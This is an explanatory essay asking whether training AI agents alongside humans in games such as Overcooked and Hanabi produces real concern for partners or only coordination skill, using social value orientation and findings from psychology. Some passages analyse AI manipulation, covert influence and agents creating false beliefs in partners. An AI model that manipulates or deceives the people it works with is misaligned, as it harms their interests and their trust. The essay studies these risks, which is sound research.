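# Does training alongside humans make AI agents prosocial or only better at coordination?

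## What is co-play training, and what would count as caring?

Co-play training prepares an AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions, to work alongside people. The agent practises a shared task with human partners, with recorded human play, or with models that stand in for humans, and its developers adjust it based on how well the pair performs. Researchers have mostly studied the method in cooperative games, where it tends to produce better partners. It is harder to test whether the method also produces concern for the partner.

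In a simple video game, a counter divides a kitchen, with a person on one side and an agent on the other. The person has a pot of finished soup but no plate. The agent puts a plate on the counter where the person can reach it, and the person serves the soup.

The agent may put the plate on the counter to help the person. If so, its behaviour tracks what the person needs, and it would do something similar in a different room with no points at stake. Or it may do so only because the plate raises the score. Training rewarded served soup, which needs a plate, and the person may affect the agent's behaviour only as a means of turning plates into points. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in the kitchen, so observing the agent there can't distinguish them. They make different predictions outside it, for instance when the move that earns the most reward would leave the partner worse off,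 or when a bystander (someone whom the agent's actions affect but who is neither its partner nor its user) needs help that earns no reward.

### How an agent learns from a score

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and an algorithm changes the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may meet. The policy need not contain anything like a wish for points, so "it does this for the score" is shorthand for saying that training strengthened this behaviour.

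Developers also have to choose whom the agent practises with. In self-play, the partner or opponent is a copy of the agent, often an earlier version. Agents trained this way have beaten human experts at Go. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to explain why that success may not carry over to cooperation. In the competitive game, an agent that plans for its opponent's best reply might expect 3 points, and it gets 7 if the human blunders. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the branch worth 8 because it assumes its partner will also play perfectly, but the human makes a mistake and the pair gets 1.

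Their remedy was a human proxy, a model that imitates recorded human play. For each of five kitchen layouts, they recorded about 16 games between people and fitted models that predict a human's next action from the state of the game. They used half of the recordings to build a practice partner for the agent and the other half to build a stand-in human for the test. During practice, they treated the partner model's choices as part of the game's dynamics, formally no different from the soup's cooking time. We cannot tell from the set-up alone how the resulting policy will treat people elsewhere, but the training signal reflects the partner's interests only through the shared score.

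It also matters how far the players' interests agree. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, arrange games on a line from pure common interest to pure conflict. The simplest common-interest game is the common-payoff game, in which every player receives the same reward. Between the two extremes is a wide range of mixed-motive games, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. In one of their examples, a driver wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver may be willing to open a gap, but only if the first driver will move on through it rather than stay in the lane. Trust and commitment become problems in such cases. Overcooked and Hanabi, the two most common games in this research, are both at the common-interest end.

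### Overcooked and Hanabi

In Carroll and colleagues' version of Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen. At each timestep, a player can move up, down, left or right, stand still, or "interact" with what is in front of them, for example by picking up an onion or putting one on a counter. A soup takes three onions in a pot and 20 timesteps of cooking. When a player puts the soup on a plate and delivers it to the serving area, both players receive a reward of 20, regardless of how much each contributed.

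The difficulty comes from the layouts. Forced Coordination resembles the divided room above because neither player can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, an efficient pair passes onions over the counter instead of carrying them around it. Asymmetric Advantages gives each player a better position for a different job, but a pair can still go wrong. In one example, the person stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still lacks an onion. Ideally, the person would add the onion and the agent would deliver the soup. But the person appears to be going for a plate, and an agent that expects perfect play goes for one too.

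Hanabi is a card game for two to five players in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one ascending stack in each colour. On a turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight information tokens, and the team regains a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives. A team that loses all three scores zero, and any other team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25.

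Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game, too few to spell out the colour and rank of all 25 cards the team needs. Players therefore infer extra information from the choice of hint. If a teammate points to one red card when other useful hints were available, the player holding it can infer that the card is ready to play. Some of these inferences rely on conventions, which are arbitrary ways of acting or signalling that work because both partners expect them. Others draw on theory of mind, the ability to infer another's beliefs, goals and intentions.

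Experienced human players go further with a move called the finesse. Suppose Ann tells Carl that one of his cards is a 2, and Carl assumes it is ready to play. It is the red 2, and the red 1 is not yet on the table. Bob, whose turn comes between theirs, can see Carl's card and expects the mistake. The only sensible reason for Ann's hint is that Bob himself holds the red 1, so he plays it, and Carl can then safely play the 2. The hint gets two cards played, which helps everyone, including Carl, but it works by giving Carl a false belief. Even a purely cooperative game can therefore reward skill at creating false beliefs in teammates.

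To play either game well, an agent needs a partner model, which is its internal information about what its partner can do, believes, wants or will do next. In the kitchen, it may be enough to predict roughly where the other cook is heading, but to use a finesse, the agent has to predict what someone will wrongly believe.

### Working with strangers

Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building one agent that can work with unfamiliar teammates without agreeing on a plan beforehand. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) introduced it in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* with the example of a bicycle accident in a foreign park. Several passers-by, who do not all share a language, rush to help the injured rider. They must quickly work out who knows first aid, who has a phone and who can run fast. A good teammate has to judge what the others know and can do, and how they will react if it runs off,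 screams or calmly takes the victim's pulse.

In their proposed test of such an agent, an evaluator draws a task and a competent team, replaces one member, chosen at random, with the candidate agent, and records the team's score. The evaluator does the same with a rival candidate and repeats the process many times. The agent with the higher total counts as the better team player. This measures how well an agent pursues a goal that someone else has supplied. It does not measure concern for the rider, which the story takes for granted by making the helpers' goals "perfectly aligned" from the start.

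The field has largely kept that premise. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions of ad hoc teamwork: the agent has had no chance to coordinate with its teammates in advance, it cannot rewrite their policies but may influence their actions, and everyone has a common objective. Teammates may also have private aims, so long as these do not conflict with the common one. The survey treats zero-shot coordination, which means working well with a new partner without practicing together, as the special case where all rewards are identical. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extended ad hoc teamwork to language models, which must adapt to one another in ordinary language with no agreed protocol.

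Team scores of this kind measure coordination competence, which is the ability to achieve a high joint result with a partner, whatever the agent's motive. In their research programme, Dafoe and colleagues take agents' fundamental preferences as given and mostly leave getting those preferences right to the separate field of AI alignment. They also warn that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones.

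### Influence and manipulation

An agent that can predict how a partner will respond can choose its actions to produce that response. Influence means changing a partner's actions or strategy, for good or ill. The plate on the counter is an example. Manipulation is covert influence that serves the influencer's goal without regard to the interests of the person influenced.

Micah Carroll, first author on the Overcooked paper, later took up this problem with a different group. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyses manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

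For a trained agent, incentive is the easiest of these to establish. An agent has an incentive to behave in a certain way if doing so would increase its reward in training. One way to look for an incentive to influence a person is to draw the causal paths from the agent's actions to its reward and check whether any run through that person. In the divided kitchen they all do, because the agent can't deliver soup without its partner. Much co-play training therefore includes an incentive to influence people by design. This proves little, because the agent may never act on the incentive, and some useful systems depend on one. Carroll and colleagues mention a program that orders maths exercises, which would be useless if it did not aim to change what students believe.

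Intent is much harder. Here it means that one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective, and it implies nothing about moral status. Some proposed tests check whether the agent had alternatives and whether its action was the best one by its own world model, but many trained agents have no world model that anyone can simply read out. Another approach is to change how the agent's actions affect the world and see whether its policy adapts to keep influencing the person. Researchers have not agreed on any of these tests. A legal analysis, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), considers imputing intent from the aims of the designers or users, or from foreseeable effects, though this becomes more complicated once a learned system acts independently of its designer.

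Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows and assents, and from coercion, where the person knows but does not assent. Asking people is an unreliable way to measure covertness, because they misjudge how such systems work and a leading question encourages them to say yes. It is also doubtful that manipulation must be covert. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but gives guilt trips as a difficult case, since they can work openly.

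Judging whether an agent has harmed someone requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. People change anyway, often for the better, so their starting state is a poor baseline, and choosing any other baseline is partly a value judgement. Suppose an agent steers its partner round the kitchen by blocking corridors. The agent has an incentive to do this and may have something like intent, and the partner may not notice. Whether the agent has harmed the partner depends on whether the partner had interests besides making soup, such as playing the game their own way.

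### What caring would mean

Psychology has no settled definition of prosocial behavior. Pfattheicher, Nielsen and Thielmann (2021), in *Prosocial behavior and altruism*, checked 273 articles on these subjects from four psychology journals and found a relevant definition in only 70. Some definitions count any action that benefits another, whatever the motive, and by that standard the agent with the plate is already prosocial. Others depend on intention. Pfattheicher and colleagues give the example of an employee who compliments a superior in the hope of promotion. The compliment is prosocial on an intention-based definition, because the employee intends the superior to feel good, but it is not altruistic, because the superior's pleasure is only a means. A cook that passes plates purely for points would be in much the same position as this employee.

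On the standard philosophical account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, a person acts altruistically when an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being moves them. Such a desire is difficult to look for in a neural network. Researchers who compare species also need criteria that do not depend on what their subjects report, but *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, a framework for humans and other primates, still requires behaviour to be intentional and voluntary as well as beneficial to others. Economists ask whether the actor gives something up to benefit someone else, which is more practical because an experimenter can set up that choice and observe the result. As Pfattheicher and colleagues observe, this definition and definitions by motive both exclude self-interested help.

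A prosocial disposition is a stable tendency to act for others' interests, even when this reduces the agent's own reward and even in situations unlike training. "Caring" is short for this disposition, and it describes behaviour without implying anything about feelings. The flattering employee would qualify if the definition didn't require a willingness to give up reward. The tendency must also extend to new situations, because otherwise a mere habit of passing plates might count. A deployed agent often receives no reward, so for it, giving up reward has to mean giving up an outcome of the kind that training rewarded. Social value orientation partly measures this disposition as an angle that expresses how much weight an agent gives to another's payoff relative to its own.

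Caring in this sense doesn't have to be unconditional. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, separates cooperativeness from pure altruism. Its example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both betray. An agent that always cooperates in this game is easy to exploit, and few people would deploy it.

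### Capability and propensity

All these definitions rely on a distinction between capability, what an agent can do, and propensity, what it tends to do when it has the choice. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* uses deception as an example, since being able to deceive is different from tending to. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with high communication skills and a low tendency to manipulate. Such a system will probably do worse at persuasion tasks, and a tester who saw only the poor result might wrongly conclude that it lacked communication skills. The distinction also matters for partner models because, as the Cooperative AI Foundation notes elsewhere, the ability to understand other agents can improve cooperation and also deception and manipulation.

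Capabilities and propensities need different mathematical models. In a standard model of capability, the probability of success on a task is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the agent's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the probability changes around b, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the probability of success. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ)), and rescale the result. Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. Readiness to give way to a partner plausibly works like this, since two cooks who meet in a doorway will collide if neither ever yields and get stuck if both always do.

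They also made their test questions easy, so that wrong answers would reflect a tendency and not a lack of skill. Researchers chose Overcooked and Hanabi, by contrast, because coordination in them is hard, which makes a high score good evidence of competence but poor evidence of anything else.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, with separate scales for altruism, cooperativeness and Machiavellianism. It defines cooperativeness as preferring joint outcomes and altruism as valuing other players' gains, so an agent could be strongly cooperative without being very altruistic. The tools are still rough. One language model wrote the questions and recorded the range of propensity levels that should lead to the right answer on each. A second model, given only the scoring guide and the finished question, chose exactly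 the same range 30.5% of the time and came within one level at both ends 83.2% of the time.

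## Why might cooperating make an agent care about others?

People who depend on one another often come to care about one another, and the hopeful view of co-play training is that agents might too. The argument is that our ancestors needed partners to survive, so those who wanted to help their partners did better than those who merely knew how to, and that people can also change within a lifetime, becoming more generous under rules that reward cooperation, even where generosity earns them nothing. Cooperating also teaches people to understand each other, and people who understand others tend to treat them better. If an agent learns in a similar enough way, co-play should give it a prosocial disposition as well as coordination competence. There is some evidence for the claims about people, though its quality is uneven, and extending them to agents is harder to defend.

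### Needing a partner

*Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Tomasello, Melis and colleagues, 2012) begins with collaboration that benefits everyone involved, whereas most theories of human cooperation begin with altruism and try to explain how it could have survived natural selection. The paper's model is the Stag Hunt, a game in which each hunter can catch a hare alone or give it up to help catch a stag, which is worth more but takes two hunters. Its interdependence hypothesis is that humans at some point came to depend on collaborative foraging, which gave each hunter a direct interest in whether the others were alive, well and willing to hunt again.

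Natural selection favours helping a potential partner when sB > C, where B is the benefit to the partner, C is the loss to the helper, and s is the helper's stake in the partner. The rule has the same form as the standard one for helping relatives, with the stake in place of the degree of kinship. For example, if a partner's survival would eventually bring the helper 1.3 more offspring, natural selection favours a sacrifice of 1.2 to save the partner. The helper benefits even if the partner never returns the favour, as long as the two hunt together again, which the partner wants to do anyway.

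On this account, natural selection favored only reproductive success, yet it produced people with an unselfish wish for their friends to be well. This appeals to those who hope that training alongside humans makes agents prosocial. By analogy, a training signal that rewards only making soup could still produce an agent that looks after the other cook.

Partner choice also favored caring about others. Nobody wanted to hunt with people who took all the meat or avoided the dangerous work. Tomasello and colleagues argue that when people can watch each other closely, actually being a good partner is the best way to appear to be one.

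Much of the evidence comes from comparing young children with chimpanzees. In one experiment, two chimpanzees had to pull both ends of a rope to bring in a platform of food. They often managed it when each had a separate pile. When there was a single pile in the middle, the dominant animal often took everything, and cooperation broke down over repeated trials. Pairs of three-year-olds collaborated readily in both versions. Three-year-olds also shared rewards more equally after earning them together than after working side by side or doing no work, while chimpanzees shared just as rarely in all three cases. Children who had already received their own reward kept working until their partner had one too.

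These results link collaboration with fairness at an age when children have hardly begun to enforce social norms. They do not show how the link arose, and Tomasello and colleagues call their account speculative. The anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, commenting on the paper, doubts that the Stag Hunt applies, since a chimpanzee that leaves a fig tree to chase a monkey can return to the figs afterwards. She also points out that children are eager for joint activity long before they can forage. Following Sarah Hrdy, she suggests that human sociability began with infants who had to win the attention of busy mothers and other helpers. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera later tried to reconcile the two accounts in *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* (2017). If Hawkes is right, concern for others comes less from shared tasks than from a long childhood spent depending on other people's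 goodwill, and co-play training includes nothing similar.

Even if the hypothesis is correct, under sB > C an agent has no reason to help someone in whom it has no stake. Tomasello and colleagues explain concern beyond immediate partners with a second step, in which competition between groups made each person depend on their whole society. That accounts for kindness to a stranger from the same group, but it also led people to favour their own group over outsiders. An agent's concern could easily exclude bystanders to its work.

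### Do rewards for cooperating make people generous?

Natural selection works over many generations, whereas co-play training changes a single agent, so experiments on learning are a closer comparison. In the best-known of these, *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand first had people play under rules that made cooperation either profitable or unprofitable, then measured how they behaved in games where cooperating could not bring any future reward.

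In the first stage, 96 people at a Harvard laboratory played a series of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Players who both cooperated got 4 units each, and players who both defected got 1 each. Under the cooperative rules, a player who defected on a cooperator got 5, the cooperator got nothing, and the pair played another round with probability 7/8. Under the uncooperative rules, the defector got 6 and the probability of another round was 1/8.

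Selfish players have reason to cooperate in the long games but not in the short ones. If half of the possible partners in a long game always defect and the other half play tit-for-tat (cooperating at first, then copying the other player's last move), a player can expect 19.5 units per game from playing tit-for-tat and 10 from always defecting. In the short games, defecting on a cooperator gains 2 units at once, and the expected later loss is less than half a unit even if the partner never cooperates again. People learned to cooperate in the long games and to defect in the short ones.

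Everyone then played several one-shot games with anonymous partners. The most informative was the dictator game, in which one player divides 100 units with a recipient who has no say. People who had played under the cooperative rules gave away 22.7% on average, compared with 9.5% for the others. Expectations about the recipient's response cannot explain this gap, because the recipient does nothing. Wealth cannot explain it either, because Peysakhovich and Rand adjusted the starting sums, and the more generous group reached the second stage with slightly less money.

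The recipients had also been through the first stage, so the dictators may have judged them by the partners they had just met. To rule this out, Peysakhovich and Rand reran the dictator game with 237 Americans online and recipients who had taken no part in the earlier games. Giving was 27.4% after cooperative rules and 16.5% after uncooperative ones.

Other experiments had similar results. In *From good institutions to good norms*, Stagnaro, Arechar and Rand had 516 people play ten rounds of a game in groups of three. One of the three researchers also worked on the original study. Contributions to a common pot benefited the group but cost the contributor. Some groups faced random inspections and fines for contributing less than the maximum. Their members later gave a stranger 32.4% of their money in a dictator game, compared with 25.3% for people from groups without inspections. The figures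 were 36.8% and 25.2% when the dictator game came straight after the group game, and 28.1% and 25.5% when another short game came in between. The smaller gap could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to establish that the order mattered.

In *Spillover Effects of Institutions on Cooperative Behavior, Preferences, and Beliefs*, Engl, Riedl and Weber (2021) gave groups two identical games of this kind and enforced cooperation in only one. Cooperation also rose in the other. In the study's 2017 working paper, Engl and colleagues estimated this spillover at up to 30 to 40 per cent of the direct effect and found stronger prosocial preferences, even towards strangers.

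So rewarding cooperation can change what people do when the reward is gone, which is the best evidence for the hopeful side. It is less clear that people came to care more about others. *Habits of Virtue* had no group that skipped the first stage, so it can't show whether the cooperative rules made people kinder or the uncooperative rules made them meaner. The first stage also took less than 20 minutes, and nobody measured how long its effects lasted. Peysakhovich and Rand mention two earlier experiments in which the rules changed partway through so that cooperation no longer paid. Players' first decisions under the new rules were still fairly cooperative, but cooperation soon fell to almost nothing. That decline fits a habit better than a prosocial disposition, which should have lasted.

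Peysakhovich and Rand explain their results by habit. On their account, behaviour that usually benefits people becomes their intuitive default, which they can override if they stop to think. They gave their subjects three short arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers. The earlier rules had a clear effect on generosity among the 65 people who got at least one wrong, but the effect nearly vanished among the 31 who got all three right.

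Researchers dispute the wider theory that intuition favours cooperation. *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?* reports repeated failures to reproduce one of the theory's founding results, while Stagnaro and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 51 studies that supports it. If the theory is right, it is a problem for anyone who hopes to train agents this way, because an agent that reasons at length before it acts may resemble the 31 careful subjects more than the 65 hasty ones.

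### Does understanding others make people kinder?

Co-play rewards an agent for modelling its partner, so the case that it makes agents prosocial would be stronger if understanding others tended to lead to kindness. In children the two are linked, but only weakly. Imuta, Henry and colleagues combined 76 studies of 6,432 children aged between 2 and 12 in *Theory of mind and prosocial behavior in childhood*. Children with a better theory of mind scored higher on prosocial behaviour, with a correlation of 0.19. The link held for helping, cooperating and comforting, and was slightly stronger from the age of six.

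A correlation of 0.19 means that differences in theory of mind account for under 4% of the variation in prosocial behaviour. The studies also measured both at about the same time, so they can't show whether one causes the other. Understanding others may make children kinder, but kind children may also have more friends and so get more practice at understanding people, or talkative families may encourage both.

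The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which the primate psychologists Andrew Whiten and Richard Byrne made well known in the 1980s, is a less friendly account of where this understanding came from. An animal that lives in a group competes for food, mates and rank with others about as clever as itself. If it can predict its rivals, pick useful allies and deceive at the right moment, it leaves more offspring, and its descendants then face cleverer rivals. On this view, cooperation is one tactic among several, and there is no reason to expect an animal that is good at reading others to care about them.

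Chimpanzees can work together while each pursues its own interest. When a group hunts a monkey, some chase it while others cut off its escape. Tomasello and colleagues suspect that each chimpanzee goes where it has the best chance of catching the monkey, given where the others are, rather than following a plan with assigned roles. In an experiment they describe, a chimpanzee could open a door to let a second one into the room. Chimpanzees sometimes did this when the task needed two animals, but when one could get the food alone, it left the other outside. The agent that puts a plate on the counter may likewise be working with its partner only because doing so serves its own goal.

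The two hypotheses are compatible, since Tomasello and colleagues are describing what humans added to a competitive ape psychology. But humans kept the older competitive skills. *Social cognition and bullying* (Sutton, Smith and Swettenham, 1999) tested how well 193 children aged 7 to 10 understood the thoughts and feelings of characters in stories. Ringleader bullies did better than their followers, their victims, and the children who defended the victims, so a better understanding of other minds can hardly explain why the defenders stepped in.

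Later research is more mixed but does not reverse this picture. *Theory of Mind and physical bullying in preschool children* cites some studies in which preschool bullies understood others well and some in which they understood them poorly. The largest synthesis, *A meta-analytic review of the association between theory of mind and aggression* (2024), covers 83 studies and 41,650 people. People with a better theory of mind were slightly less aggressive overall, with a correlation of −0.15, but bullying had no association with theory of mind. Bullying is the form of aggression most likely to need planning and an audience, so understanding others may help a skilled bully about as much as it helps a kind child.

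### From people to trained agents

All these studies were of people. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way the brain does, argues that the comparison with trained agents fails because human brains have innate social drives. He describes the brain as a kind of reinforcement learner. One part learns a model of the world and makes plans, while another supplies the innate drives that determine what feels good or bad. These include hunger, pain and the social drives that make other people's feelings matter to us directly. Learning finds ways to satisfy the drives but does not create them.

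Byrnes thinks an agent whose reward includes no drive to care about others won't develop one just by being around them. It will learn what they do and how to use them, as people can learn to use and even repair a calculator without growing fond of it. On this view, an agent rewarded for serving soup would learn a lot about the other cook without wanting anything for that cook's sake.

If Byrnes is right, natural selection made humans kind by changing their drives, which are the human counterpart of an agent's reward function. Co-play training changes the agent's policy but not its reward function. A closer parallel to evolution would be an automated search over many possible reward functions. Byrnes accepts that such a search might produce kindness, but he expects developers to write the reward function themselves because the search would cost too much.

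However, reward does not fully determine what an agent learns to pursue. In the divided kitchen, the agent scores only when the person on the other side has a plate, so training could produce an agent whose goal is for its partner to have what they need. Nothing would remove that goal once training stops. But a common-payoff game does little to encourage it, because every partner needs plates and onions for the same soup. A policy that tracks what soup-making requires will score as well as one that tracks what the person needs, and it seems the more likely result because it is simpler.

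Games with conflicting interests might do more than Overcooked to make an agent care about others. An agent whose partner can retaliate or leave has to find out what that partner wants and accommodate it. In the interdependence hypothesis, Tomasello and colleagues say that early hunters had to share the spoils, coordinate their decisions and deal with free riders. In their account, coordination selected for better communication and planning, while generosity came largely from the need to share and to be chosen again as a partner. Overcooked requires only coordination, because the players have a common payoff with nothing to divide, and a cook gains nothing by idling. So the theory most often used to support the hopeful view predicts that Overcooked will mainly train skill. But accommodating a partner who might leave can also be pure strategy, as it was for the selfish players in the long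 Prisoner's Dilemmas.

Those who hope that cooperating makes an agent care about others can give a different reply for language models. Before any cooperation training, a language model learns to predict a vast amount of human writing, in which people keep promises, comfort friends and condemn cheats. It has no innate social drives, but it can already imitate people who do. Cooperation training would then only need to strengthen a disposition it already has in some form. Byrnes's argument is about agents that learn mainly from reward, and he leaves open whether imitating human text can make a model kind.

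*Habits of Virtue* fits this version of the argument better than the original one. Participants probably learned which of their existing norms applied in the laboratory, since twenty minutes of play cannot have taught anyone generosity from nothing. Cooperation training might similarly teach a language model which of its existing norms apply, and researchers have begun to test whether the effect carries over to new settings. But the human writing that models learn from is also full of flatterers, con men and ringleaders. A partner who cooperates well in a game could be decent or manipulative, and if both earn the same reward, the training does not favour either.

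### What each side predicts

Suppose an agent learns to cook with a partner in a kitchen divided by a counter. Its developers then stop training and remove the counter, so the agent can make soup alone. The partner is shut in a storeroom, and letting the partner out takes time the agent could have used to make another soup. If cooperating makes the agent care about others, it should open the door at least some of the time, both for its partner and for a bystander who has never cooked with it. If Byrnes is right, the agent will make the soup instead, like the chimpanzee that could get the food alone.

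An agent might open the door out of habit, so the test would have to vary what the partner wants. If the partner had gone into the storeroom for some peace and quiet, an agent acting out of habit would still open the door, whereas one that cared would learn to leave the partner alone. Habit should also fade quickly if training resumes with a reward for soup alone. Concern might fade too, since training can change almost anything in a network, but people who think cooperating makes agents care should expect concern to last longer than habit.

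The choice of game and the agent's starting point should also matter. If the interdependence hypothesis carries over to machines, agents that must share rewards and compete to be chosen as partners will be more generous than agents trained on a common payoff. If kindness comes from human text, cooperation training should make a language model more generous but have no such effect on an agent trained only in the kitchen game. And if agents trained from scratch, with no reward for anyone else's welfare, reliably gave up soup to benefit strangers, Byrnes would have to explain why.

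## Can a shared score reveal whether an agent cares?

Studies of co-play training usually report the score an agent and its partner earn together. In a common-payoff game, that score can't show whether the agent cares about its partner, because the best way to play is the same whether it cares or not. We can use a formula from psychology to work out how different two agents can be and still play alike, and what kind of situation would make them play differently.

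### Concern as an angle

Psychologists measure social value orientation by asking people to divide money. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, calculate it from six such choices. In one, a person keeps any amount x between 50 and 100, and a stranger receives 150 − x. Murphy and colleagues average what the person keeps and what the stranger gets over the six choices, subtract 50 from each average, and convert the ratio of the two results into an angle. Someone who always keeps as much as possible scores close to 0°, and someone who always gives as much as possible scores about 61°. They tested this measure and two older ones on 56 people. On average, 59% scored as prosocial and 35% as individualistic.

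The angle can also define what an agent wants. For two players, the agent's utility U is:

U = cos(θ) × own payoff + sin(θ) × partner's payoff

where θ is the agent's social value orientation. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) uses a formula of this kind to make a self-driving car yield to pedestrians. At 0° the agent is an egoist and gives its partner's payoff no weight. At 45° it weighs both payoffs equally, and at 90° it is a pure altruist. A negative angle means spite, since the agent counts its partner's loss as a gain. Beyond 90° the agent would want to make itself worse off, so researchers usually ignore those angles, as *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) does.

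### Why they all make the same soup

In a common-payoff game, both payoffs equal R, so the formula becomes:

U = cos(θ) × R + sin(θ) × R = (cos θ + sin θ)R

The agent's actions don't affect the number in brackets. As long as that number is positive, the policy with the highest expected R also has the highest expected U. The number is positive for every θ between −45° and 135°, so all agents in that range have the same best policy.

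The bracket equals 1 for both the egoist and the altruist, about 1.4 for an agent at 45°, and about 0.37 for a mildly spiteful agent at −30°. The mildly spiteful agent would accept a small loss to inflict a larger one on its partner, but it can't do this in Overcooked because both players lose the same 20 points for every soup it spoils. It therefore passes plates as reliably as the altruist. Only a very spiteful agent, such as one at −60°, would prefer to spoil the soup.

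This holds for any partner. Replacing a copy of the agent with a human proxy or a real person changes each policy's expected score and may change which policy scores highest. But every agent between −45° and 135° still ranks policies by expected R, so the same policy is best for all of them. Training with people can therefore make an agent a much better partner without revealing any more about θ than self-play does. Giving the partner twice the agent's reward for each soup wouldn't reveal more either. The bracket would become cos θ + 2 sin θ, which is positive from about −27° to 153°, so all agents in that range would still rank policies the same way.

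The result also doesn't depend on this particular formula. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) subtract a penalty from the agent's own reward. The penalty grows with the gap between θ and the angle of the rewards the players actually receive. When the players always receive equal rewards, the actual angle is 45° once they score, so the agent can't change the penalty by playing differently. The paper instead studies orientation in two mixed-motive games, where populations of agents at 0°, 45° and 90° earned clearly different totals.

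This difficulty is part of a wider problem with inferring goals from behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions can often fit the same behaviour equally well, even with unlimited data. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for some kinds of data, two reward functions can be indistinguishable in the training environment, however long the agent is observed there, yet differ by any amount wherever a new environment works differently.

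### A choice that separates them

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions. Action A pays 10 to the agent and 10 to its partner. Action B pays 12 to the agent and 3 to its partner. Their utilities are:

A: 10 cos θ + 10 sin θ

B: 12 cos θ + 3 sin θ

The agent prefers A when 7 sin θ is greater than 2 cos θ. For θ between −90° and 90°, cos θ is positive, so dividing by it gives tan θ > 2/7, or θ above about 16°. The altruist chooses A, while the egoist and the mildly spiteful agent choose B. An agent at 10° also chooses B, although it gives its partner's payoff some weight.

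One choice therefore shows only which side of 16° the agent is on. In general, if choosing B instead of A raises the agent's payoff by g and lowers its partner's by l, the agent prefers A when tan θ > g/l. If B gave the agent 17, the threshold would rise to 45°, so a series of choices with different payoffs can narrow down the angle.

When helping doesn't change the helper's own payoff, the threshold falls to 0°. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) puts language models in this position, with the same payoff whether they send a teammate information or withhold it. Selfish incentives therefore can't explain why a model would withhold the information. Sending it is weaker evidence of caring, because the model may only be following an instruction to help the group.

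Action A pays both players the same, so an agent might also prefer it because it dislikes unequal outcomes. A researcher could check this by offering the agent a choice between A and an action C that pays the agent 10 and its partner 14. Any agent with an angle between 0° and 180° prefers C, whereas one that only dislikes inequality prefers A. To separate these two motives in people, Murphy and colleagues include nine extra questions.

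The example assumes that the researcher knows what each player wants. Often they don't, and a cook who blocks the pot may be spiteful or may just like cooking. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025) estimate what each agent wants for itself together with how much weight it gives to what others want. They prove that, under certain conditions, a researcher can recover both by watching each agent in more than one group.

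They tested the idea in a simulated kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One chef valued deliveries, one valued cooking, and one valued both. The method's error in estimating altruism was 0.8% of that expected from random guessing when it observed all three pairs, and 7.6% when it observed the same amount of play from only one pair. New partners are informative here because the chefs want different things. In a common-payoff game, everyone wants the same soup, so changing partners doesn't change the formula.

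### The limits of the argument

The argument concerns best policies, so it doesn't show that training is equally likely to produce every disposition between −45° and 135°. Some may be easier for a network to learn, and a language model starts with dispositions learned from human writing, which training on a shared score creates no pressure to remove. An agent could therefore finish co-play training with real concern for its partner, but its high score wouldn't be evidence of that concern.

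The formula also assumes that the agent has a single θ. A trained network may not have one, and may act like an altruist in one situation and an egoist in another.

The two players' payoffs in training are also not always equal. Finishing a soup takes many steps, so developers often add small rewards along the way. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) uses 60 points for a served dish in one kitchen, plus 3 for putting an item in a pot, 3 for picking up a useful dish and 5 for picking up soup. If both players receive these extra points, the argument still holds. If only the player who does the job receives them, an egoist will want to fetch the dish itself, while an altruist will leave it for its partner.

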